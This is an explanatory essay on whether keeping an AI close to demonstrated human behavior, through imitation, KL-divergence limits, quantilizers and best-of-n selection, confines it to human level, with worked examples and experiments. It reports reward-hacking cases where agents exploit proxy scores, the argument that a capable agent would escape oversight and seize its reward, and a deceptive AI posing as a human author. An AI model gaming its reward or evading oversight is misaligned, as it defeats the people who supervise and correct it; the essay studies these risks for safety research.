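# Whether keeping an AI close to demonstrated behavior limits it to the demonstrator's level

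## The proposal to stay near demonstrated behavior, and the argument that it limits AI

Imitation learning methods train an AI system to do a task the way a skilled person or group does it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines imitation learning as learning a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The demonstrator is the person or group whose recorded behavior the AI learns from, and an imitator is a system that learns only to predict or reproduce that behavior.

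The best-known imitators are base models, which are language models that developers have so far trained only to predict text. Their demonstrators are all the people who wrote that text. Developers track how well a base model imitates by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text held back from training. The loss is the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 8, or a loss of about 2.1, means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

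Some AI safety researchers propose restraining a capable AI by having it imitate trusted people, or at least stay close to what they already do. Distributional conservatism means keeping an agent's actions, and the situations it gets into, close to the base distribution for safety. The base distribution is the spread of actions the demonstrator would take, or a model's estimate of that spread. A departure is behavior that is rare or impossible under the base distribution.

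The main objection to keeping an AI close to demonstrated behavior is that an AI that acts as people do will perform only about as well as they do, so its makers will lose to developers who give their systems more freedom. The strength of this objection depends on what "close" means and on whose performance the AI has to beat.

### Why familiar actions might be safer

People have already seen how demonstrated actions turn out. When thousands of accountants have closed their companies' books in much the same way, they have found most of the ways it goes wrong and worked out how to fix them. Nobody has that experience with an action a machine has just invented.

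Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to raise a reward, and the agent tends to invent actions along the way. The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that may differ from what people value. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) collect cases where the two differed. Researchers who rewarded a simulated humanoid for walking got a bizarre gait. Agents that picked links for social media sites to maximize clicks succeeded, but also affected users in ways the designers did not intend. A far more capable agent, they argue, would probably recognize an incentive to escape oversight and take control of the reward itself. Keeping the agent near a familiar policy is meant to prevent this, because outcomes that are very unlikely under that policy stay unlikely. By their account, the developers of all the leading language models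 of 2024 applied reinforcement learning to a base model and penalized the result for straying from it.

Arbital's *Against mimicry* gives the same reason in favor of outright copying, despite its title. An AI that does what you would do will not plot to take over the world unless you would, and anyone can follow the explanation. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider giving a system the sole objective of doing what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. If a system optimized that objective correctly, they write, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had the system's capabilities.

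Familiar outcomes can be bad, and Cohen and colleagues require only that the demonstrator avoid the particular disasters at issue. An action that is familiar in some circumstances may be unfamiliar in others, so the definition of conservatism covers situations as well as actions. For example, it is ordinary for one person to sell a thousand shares, but not for a million copies of a program each to do so in the same second.

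### How close is close

Suppose a demonstrator takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10%. An exact imitator would choose each action with the same probability. Exact imitation is the strictest kind of conservatism, and real systems only approximate it because, as Arbital points out, a machine that beats people in many respects may be unable to match them in others.

A much looser rule is to stay within the support, the set of actions to which the base distribution gives more than zero probability. Under this rule, the agent may take B every time but may not take a third action, C, that the demonstrator never takes. The rule doesn't limit how often the agent takes an action, so one that demonstrators take once in a million times is as permissible as the most common one.

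A bounded distance from the base distribution is stricter than staying within the support and looser than exact imitation. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, in units called nats. For an agent's policy π and a base distribution β, with the sum running over all actions a, it is

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) )

The result is how much evidence, on average, one action gives an observer that the agent, rather than the demonstrator, took it. In the two-action case, its value is as follows.

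| What the agent does | Calculation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 10% | both ratios are 1 | 0 |
| Always A | ln(1/0.9) | 0.105 nats |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) | 0.51 nats |
| Always B | ln(1/0.1) | 2.30 nats |
| C, however seldom | division by zero | infinite |

Any finite limit therefore keeps the agent within the support, and it also restricts how far the agent can favor rare actions. (A quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, bounds the distance by another route.)

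The protection a limit gives depends on its size. If demonstrators choose a disastrous action once in a million times, a limit of 0.1 nats on that choice lets the agent take the action up to about 1.2% of the time, and a limit of 1 nat up to about 9.5%. So the assurance that unlikely outcomes stay very unlikely holds only for tight limits or for even rarer outcomes.

Developers also seldom have the true base distribution, so they measure distance from an imperfect model of the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never takes action C, but the model was trained on too little data to rule C out and gives it a 1% probability. An agent that matches the model exactly is then at zero distance from the model and at infinite distance from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that an agent and a demonstrator can both be close to the same model while the agent is infinitely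 far from the demonstrator.

An imitator that asks for help can narrow this gap. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe one that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability given by any of them. When the models disagree, those probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator hands the choice back to the demonstrator with the leftover probability. The authors can put an upper bound on the probability of an event under the imitator if the event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. In their toy test, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it asked for help on an average of 487 out of 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

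### Whose level the AI has to pass

The demonstrator's level is how well the demonstrator does the task. For a group of demonstrators, this could mean the level of the average member, the best member or the whole group, and these can differ widely. Suppose fifty engineers each attempt the same hundred problems. The average engineer solves 35, the best solves 60, and 90 are solved by at least one of the fifty. An AI that solves 70 does better than every individual engineer but worse than the group. If the engineers pooled their knowledge, they might also solve a few problems that none of them could solve alone, which would raise the group's level above 90.

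Claims about the limits of imitation often don't specify whether the source is one person or a group. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that even a perfect imitator can perform only as well as the source it imitates, but that source could be one engineer or all fifty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sees no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize beyond the humans in the training data, but it distinguishes imitation from asking a model to predict what humans would do under a stated condition. Such a model might predict that more capable people would exist under that condition and produce the work they would produce, which could surpass that of anyone it has seen. It still could not produce anything that no conceivable human could, but that limit is far above the level of the average engineer.

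The demonstrator's level can also be a minimum for the AI. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a cautious reinforcement learner that consults a human mentor less and less, while its performance approaches at least the mentor's. The paper argues informally that the agent should surpass the mentor. An agent with no pessimism would be close to optimal, and humans are not, so an agent with some pessimism should still do modestly better than a human, unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism rises.

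### The competitiveness argument

A safer AI system is competitive if it performs well enough, at a low enough cost, for people to use it instead of a less safe one. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system does the jobs people want advanced AI for. He considers doing nothing an unacceptable proposal because, although it is quite safe in itself, it leaves the world as dangerous as before.

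The case against distributional conservatism is mostly about performance. Laid out in steps, it goes:

1. The benefits people want from advanced AI need better-than-human performance.
2. Better-than-human performance needs actions that humans would not take.
3. A conservative agent does not take those actions.
4. Less cautious developers build agents that do.
5. Therefore the cautious developers lose, and the safety of their systems protects nobody.

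Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the most drastic case for the first premise, that the benefits need better-than-human performance, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. The benefit he has in mind is survival. Because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects five other developers to be able to build a system capable of destroying the world about two years after the leading developer can. A weak, safe system would not stop them. He therefore argues that the careful developer needs an AI that can carry out a "pivotal act", a single very large task that prevents anyone else from building the dangerous system. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He also denies that there is any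 weak pivotal act, one that a weak, safe AI could carry out. He argues that if people could work out how to do the job themselves, they could do it today, and says nobody has named a weaker act that would suffice.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, discuss less apocalyptic benefits, such as new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs. They are also the plainest advocates of the second premise, that surpassing humans means acting as humans would not. They write that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important tasks, because the insights that matter lie outside existing human data. They suggest that an AI that had learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and that only experimenting on the world and observing the results could have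 corrected it.

Yudkowsky reaches the same premise by considering a pivotal act. He argues that such an act will depend on facts the AI has discovered and people have not, so people could not have made the plan and cannot fully check it. He adds that words expose only the surface of human thought, which makes it hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely on imitating them. Taylor and colleagues raise the concern that, to imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might have to learn a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be significantly harder than learning to design engines.

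Cohen and colleagues, who favor the proposal, support the third premise, that the conservative agent forgoes the valuable actions. They accept that staying near a base policy "limits the upside" of reinforcement learning, since it gives up optimal policies. The fourth premise concerns less cautious developers. Silver and Sutton urge the whole field toward agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

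In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* called imitation unlikely to be competitive with other training strategies in the longer term. It allowed that imitators might work as research assistants on other safety methods, and so help develop something better.

### A ten-step task

A small example helps distinguish performing better than humans from acting in ways no human would. A task has ten steps, and one wrong choice makes the attempt fail. Demonstrators choose correctly 90% of the time at each step, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance of ten correct choices in a row is 0.9^10, so about 35% of attempts succeed. All the demonstrators are equally good, so 35% is the success rate of both the average demonstrator and the best one.

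An agent that always chose rightly would succeed every time. Each of its choices would look ordinary, because demonstrators make the same choice nine times in ten, and about 35% of their attempts consist of the same ten choices. KL divergence adds up over the steps, so at 0.105 nats per step this agent's distance from the demonstrators is 1.05 nats. An agent that chose rightly 95% of the time would succeed in 60% of attempts, at a distance of only 0.17 nats. The example does not show how either agent would learn which choices are right.

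If the seventh step is changed so that only a move no demonstrator makes will work, demonstrators never finish the task, although 39% of their attempts get the other nine steps right. Neither does a perfect imitator, or any other agent that only makes moves that demonstrators sometimes make, however well it chooses on the other steps. An agent that makes the required move has an infinite KL divergence from the demonstrators. If demonstrators made the move once in a million times, an agent could always make it with a divergence of 13.8 nats on that step, about thirteen times the divergence of flawless play over the whole original task.

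## How copying alone can fall short of the demonstrator or pass it

Imitators often do worse than their demonstrators, and under some conditions they do better than all of them. The competitiveness argument is based on the premise that an imitator can match the demonstrator but not exceed it.

### Copying the wrong part

In *Against mimicry* on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does. Christiano points out that, by many natural measures, the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time.

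The KL divergence is one such measure. The person never takes ten seconds, so a robot that ever stacks slowly is infinitely far from the person, while one that always fails is only ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, away. Any limit tighter than 3.0 nats rules out everything the robot can do. The trainer wants slow, successful stacking, which the person has never shown. Christiano concludes that the sensible fallback is to have the robot maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behavior. He is reluctant to do this because avoiding the problems of maximization was a reason to copy.

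Another option, known as meeting halfway, is for the person to adapt by doing the task as the machine would, while still completing it every time. The machine learns to pass for the person, and a second program learns to tell them apart. With the blocks, the person would slow down to ten seconds, which would give the robot something it could copy. Training rewards the machine only for resembling the person, never for results, so it keeps much of the safety appeal of imitation. But the machine learns only what both can do in the same way, which may be less than either can do alone. For example, if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, each can cross a room, but the machine can't learn to do so by this method.

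The same difficulty can arise in a purely mental task, such as solving a Sudoku puzzle. Suppose an AI can solve the puzzle, but not by the steps a person uses. If it is trained to fill in the grid as the person does, it will usually get it wrong. Suppose it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and its designers then reward it for solved puzzles while keeping it close to this poor copy. If they let no action become more than 100 times as likely as before, it will solve at most 1% of puzzles. If they limit the KL divergence instead, about 9.2 nats is enough for it to solve every puzzle, but that limit doesn't ensure that it works as a person would.

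### Drift, and demonstrators who learn

Even a machine that can make all the demonstrator's moves will make some of them slightly wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes how a small error such as a misaligned grasp can put a robot in a situation that no demonstration covers. If an imitator has a 1% chance of entering such a situation at each step, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without entering one. Skilled demonstrators know how to recover from slips, but they slip so rarely that their recordings may contain few examples of recovery.

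A model can also fail by averaging different demonstrations. If half the drivers in a recording pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that averages their steering drives straight into it. For these reasons, a low error in copying individual actions doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes the task, as *Physical AI* notes. One remedy is to have an expert show what to do in the situations that the robot's own actions lead to. The survey doesn't attribute these failures to imitation itself, and it cites results in which models trained on recorded human demonstrations solved tasks that reinforcement learning methods could not.

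Demonstrators also improve with practice, which an imitator may be unable to copy. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, considers a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, that watches a program learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. When training ends, developers freeze the transformer's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The transformer must then imitate a program that kept changing its own weights as it learned. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes thinks no real transformer can. He expects that a language model could imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying introductory category theory, but not the years someone spends building a field that is missing from the training data.

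Commenters replied that a model can build on its earlier work by writing notes to itself and rereading them. Byrnes answered that the model would understand notes on an unfamiliar field no better than it would understand a textbook. He suggested removing all linear algebra from a model's training data, giving it textbooks on the subject, and seeing whether it can take the subject further. He predicted that it would fail, but nobody had tried the experiment when he wrote. If he is right, a model that imitates a working scientist starts at the scientist's level and then falls behind.

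### Why a vote can beat every voter

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions under which an imitator transcends its demonstrators, meaning that its average score is higher than the best individual demonstrator's.

Exact imitation can't achieve this in their setting. They assume that each of k demonstrators is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question. An exact imitator then gives each answer with the group's average probability, and its score R is the average of the demonstrators' scores:

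R(imitator) = (1/k) · [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)] ≤ the best single R

So an exact copy of a mixed group performs like its average member.

The improvement comes from a setting called temperature, which users can change after training. At temperature 1, a model picks each action with the probability it has learned. Lowering the temperature to τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to one, which favors the more probable actions. Close to zero, the model almost always picks the most probable action. Zhang and colleagues point out that picking this action amounts to taking a vote among the demonstrators.

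Suppose two demonstrators each make the right move 40% of the time. Otherwise, the first makes mistake X and the second makes mistake Y. A model trained to copy both gives the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%. At a temperature near zero, the model makes the right move every time, even though each demonstrator is usually wrong.

The vote works only if the right answer gets more support than any single wrong one. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low temperatures beats the best demonstrator if and only if always picking the most probable action does. They also prove that a model can beat a lone demonstrator who knows the best action but sometimes acts at random, because the model leaves out the random actions. A model can also beat the best of a group of specialists who are each perfect in one area and guess elsewhere, provided the test covers at least two areas.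 With ten specialists and 20 possible moves, the right move gets 14.5% of the vote, from the one specialist who knows it and from lucky guesses, and each wrong move gets 4.5%.

In the ten-step task, where demonstrators choose correctly 90% of the time at each step, the right choice is always the most common one. If there are two choices per step, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the success rate from 35% to 88%, and the rate approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. But if the demonstrators make the same wrong choice 60% of the time at step seven, they still complete about 15% of their attempts, while a model that always picks their most common choice gets that step wrong every time and never completes the task.

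The same arithmetic applies to harmful actions. An agent that always picks the demonstrators' most common action avoids a disastrous choice that they make once in a thousand times, but it always follows a bad practice that most of them share. This rule also doesn't always keep the agent close to its demonstrators. If the most common choice at each of 40 steps has a probability of 30%, demonstrators would produce the agent's whole sequence less than once in 10²⁰ attempts, so nobody has seen where it leads, even though each action is familiar.

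### The chess models

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on a database of about a billion human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three small transformers, one each on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, the last being about an average player's rating. The training data included only the written moves and the results, not the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

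At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At temperature 1, they didn't pass their best demonstrators, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't pass its best demonstrators at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest pool of players was not varied enough. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player who makes scattered blunders, so a vote recovers the better player. But 1500-rated players are weaker than 2000-rated players because they all lack the same knowledge, not because they make scattered blunders. The researchers did find less variety of moves in the datasets that included stronger players, but they could measure this only in positions that had occurred many times, which left out most of the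 middle of the game.

Another possible explanation is that small models playing without seeing the board can't get much past 1500, whichever players they learn from, since all three ended up near that level. Zhang and Malach (2024) mention a result that counts somewhat against this in *Transcendence*, a blog post on the research. Maia 1, an earlier chess program with a different kind of network, learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500. To settle this, someone would have to vary the diversity of the games while keeping the players' strength the same.

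The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of its moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The vote mainly removed blunders. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. In chess, the vote raised weak play to average but did not improve average play, so it is a poor way to match a competitor whose system beats the best humans.

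### Learning from people who know different things

A vote doesn't help when people share the same mistakes, as they often do. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for other ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each had some of the facts right and the rest wrong. They then trained language models on paragraphs the experts wrote about these people and places.

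The vote can be very accurate when the experts' errors are scattered. In a first test with 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the others were split among many wrong ones.

When experts share misconceptions, a model can still pass them all if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, an exact imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. No vote is necessary, because the assumption that held exact imitators to the average no longer applies: the people who know a subject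 now supply most of the answers about it. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can pass both only if

E[ (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) ] > 0

where E is the average over test questions, r is how well each expert does on a question, and g is the share of the text on that question that each expert wrote. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who wrote more about it. In their experiments, models reached almost perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects.

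Somebody in the group knew the answer to each of those questions, but Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the person's country of birth. The model got 34% of such questions right, against 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts. Rewording the training paragraphs in more varied ways raised this to 37%. When the researchers let the model write out the intermediate fact, it got over 60%, because it could then answer in turn two questions that experts had already answered separately. The model had outperformed every individual, and perhaps the group as it stood, but it had not gone beyond what the experts could have worked out by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves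 out the discovery of new skills.

### Predicting people and acting like them

Some argue that learning to predict human text can take a model beyond everyone who wrote it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text, even its mistakes, can take more skill than writing it. A person can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Scientists writing a paper copy their results from their instruments, but a model that has read only as far as the methods has to work out what the experiment would show.

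*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but did not find the laws of their motion. An AI trained to predict the next position of Mars in his journal would do better the more it understood about how planets move, so training would reward it for learning laws that Brahe never knew.

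Models already predict text better than people do. In two experiments, *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* found humans consistently worse than fairly small language models at guessing the next word or word fragment and at assigning probabilities to it. At the time, people generally considered the same kind of model worse than humans at answering questions and writing code. So a model can predict text much better than its demonstrators and still do their work less well than they do.

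Rewarding an ability doesn't ensure that a model acquires it, either. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, one critic observed that people also have an incentive to predict winning lottery numbers, and that this reveals very little about what people can do. Similarly, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program can win a third of its games without learning anything about codes. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Yudkowsky replied to the critic that he was only rebutting the idea that training on human text can't reward more than human ability. The critic agreed with that rebuttal, and they were both right that the training target isn't capped at the human level. How far real models have exceeded that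 level has to be measured, and pretraining loss is part of the evidence.

An imitator can know more than the demonstrator and still do no better. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who is less error-prone than you but knows you well enough to reproduce your mistakes when she plays you. Anthropic likewise compares language models to actors or authors that can simulate characters. If a model with a master's understanding of chess has to continue a game by a 1000-rated player, the most accurate continuation includes that player's blunders. A low temperature removes the scattered blunders but keeps those that the player makes in most such positions. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* agrees that human writers don't set the limit, but allows that getting the extra knowledge out of the model may not be trivial.

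Whether a model's knowledge appears in its output depends partly on what the demonstrator was recording. Brahe's journal shows where Mars was, so a model that correctly predicts the next day's entry gives its user information Brahe didn't yet have. But Brahe also believed that the Sun circles the Earth, and a model that accurately predicts his explanation of the planets will repeat the error, however well it understands their orbits. Much of the most valuable work is more like the explanation than the journal. Someone who asks for a proof or a business plan wants a good one, but a faithful imitator produces the one its demonstrators would probably have written.

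## Selecting the best of what a demonstrator might do

Demonstrators perform better at some times than at others, and a faithful imitator reproduces that variation. An agent that considers many things its demonstrators might do and picks one that scores well can outperform them, because it makes only choices they could have made but makes the good ones more often.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a selection method that limits how much harm the agent can do. Her quantilizer ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, keeping the relative likelihoods of the actions there. At q = 1 it imitates the demonstrators exactly. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that the demonstrators ever take. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, describes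 the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

Suppose a firm's planners are equally likely to come up with any of 1,000 plans for a warehouse. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the plans by expected profit and picks one of the best 100. Each of those had one chance in 1,000 and now has one in 100, so it has become ten times likelier. The other 900 have become impossible. In general, if D(a) is the probability of an action under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

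Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does that its score leaves out, and assume that this is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The sum on the right is the demonstrators' expected hidden harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times that expected harm, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times, whatever the harm is. The worst case occurs only if every harmful action scores in the top fraction.

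A quantilizer limits the largest increase in any action's likelihood, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on KL divergence, the average (logarithmic) increase. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most ln(10), or 2.3 nats, from its demonstrators. An agent restricted only by that 2.3-nat limit could concentrate the whole change on one disastrous action, taking it about 20% of the time even if demonstrators take it once in a million times. The quantilizer can make the action at most ten times as likely, so it would take it at most once in 100,000 times.

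No other agent with the same cap can expect a higher score, because the quantilizer already gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that an agent has no guarantee at all if it ever takes an action the demonstrators would never take. The demonstrators' record puts no limit on how bad that action could be.

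The bound on a quantilizer's hidden harm depends on the assumption that hidden harm is never negative. Suppose a nurse explains patients' medicines to them in half of her visits, doing 100 points of unrecorded good each time, and rushes through the other half, doing 100 points of unrecorded harm each time. Her hidden harm averages zero, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5, which should do at most twice her average, should do none. But if it ranks visits by speed, it picks only the rushed ones and does 100 points of harm every time. Carey proves that when a score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. If the score can understate an action's value without limit but overstate it only so far, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or simply maximizing the score, and never from anything in between.

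Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the demonstrator. Ranking whole ten-step plans and picking once limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the agent must then judge the whole plan in advance.

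A common worry is that an agent that settles for "good enough" results might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get them. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer would be bizarre under its base distribution. That answer is reasonable if the demonstrators are accountants, but less so if they are machine learning engineers, for whom building a maximizer would be less unusual.

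### What more samples buy

The simplest way to select is best-of-n sampling, which draws n actions or answers from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. It has nearly the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, because it can return an action only if that action is drawn, and the chance of drawing it in n tries is at most n times its probability in the base distribution.

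For years researchers calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln(n) − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However many draws the agent takes, the most it can do is always give the good answer, which puts its KL divergence from the base at ln(2), or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice, as with long texts.

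How much better the chosen answer is depends on how widely quality varies. The table assumes that quality follows a normal distribution and that the score measures it perfectly.

| Draws (n) | Average quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the base average | KL divergence, at most | Chance of a one-in-a-million action, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 nats | 1 in 100,000 |
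| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 8.2 nats | 1 in 100 |

Only about one ordinary answer in 160 is as good as the average best-of-100 answer. But returns diminish quickly. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and allows a hundred times as much harm, but improves the average quality of the best answer by only 1.4 standard deviations.

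Which demonstrators this method can outperform depends on why quality varies. If the demonstrators are equally skilled but have good and bad days, best-of-100 performs every time about as well as they do on their best day in a hundred, which is well above any demonstrator's average. If 1,000 demonstrators each perform at a fixed level and differ only from each other, no number of draws can exceed the level of the best one. Most groups are somewhere between these cases. The normal distribution is also only a convenient approximation, since it has no upper limit and human performance presumably does.

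### A checker for the ten-step task

In the ten-step task, where demonstrators get each step right 90% of the time, selection works without anyone knowing the right choices, as long as someone can recognize a finished task. An imitator succeeds in 35% of attempts. If it makes 16 attempts and a perfect checker picks out one that worked, it fails only when all 16 fail, which happens with probability 0.65^16. It succeeds about 99.9% of the time, and it ends up 1.05 nats from the demonstrators, as far away as an agent that plays flawlessly. (The old formula would have put it at 1.84.)

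A checker also helps when voting doesn't. If the demonstrators usually make the same wrong choice at step seven and so finish only 15% of their attempts, best-of-n with a checker needs about 41 attempts to reach a 99.9% success rate.

Longer tasks are harder. With 100 steps instead of ten, one attempt in about 38,000 succeeds, and reaching 99.9% takes about 260,000 attempts.

If step seven requires a move that no demonstrator ever makes, no number of attempts is enough. If demonstrators make the move once in a million times, about 18 million attempts are enough. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so sampling from one might eventually produce a move that no person would make, but only because the model is wrong about what people would do.

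### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three modified computer games, each with a proxy score that differs from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true score subtracts a penalty for the known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers and letting it bounce there indefinitely.

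The demonstrations were recordings of people playing 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and trained a neural network to copy those. He compared the results with a network that copied all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

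The reinforcement learners all exploited the proxy, getting high proxy scores and low true ones. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got higher true scores than the reinforcement learners in all three games.

Beating plain imitation was harder. In Hopper, the quantilizer that copied the top 1% did substantially better than the imitator, but those that copied larger fractions hardly improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of these was Video Pinball, which in theory favored quantilization because it is the only one of the three games where hidden harm is never negative. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed the imitation baseline only in Hopper.

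One likely reason is that the networks had very little data to learn from in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The top 1% of recordings is nine games in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball, compared with about 38 in Hopper. A second is that the proxy scores were deliberately bad, and selecting by a bad score gains little even when it does no harm. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to human behavior prevents the worst failures of a bad score, but weak evidence that a quantilizer performs better than the human demonstrators.

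### Whether danger grows as fast as power

Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, objects that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous exactly to the extent that it becomes more powerful. A single plan sampled from a model of a good person is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. Both kinds of plan are rare under the base distribution, and lowering q makes both more likely.

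Jermyn sees a further danger when the base distribution comes from a language model. To find better and better biology, the agent has to select text that the model associates with more and more capable biologists. At some point the most plausible author of such text may be a deceptive AI pretending to be a person.

He is right that the caps on good and bad outcomes rise together, but demonstrators may produce the two at very different rates. Suppose they produce an excellent plan once in 100 attempts and a disastrous one once in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and an accurate score produces an excellent plan every time and a disastrous one at most once in ten million. If excellent plans are also one in a billion, q has to be one in a billion too, and the cap on disasters rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. So the objection is very strong for quantum chemistry problems that nobody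 can solve, but weak for work that people usually do adequately and sometimes do superbly.

A commenter on the post made the related point that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than agents with no base model to sample from, not safer than the base model itself. Even that was supposed to hold only when the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The commenter thought an unsafe base distribution was a bigger problem than the filtering.

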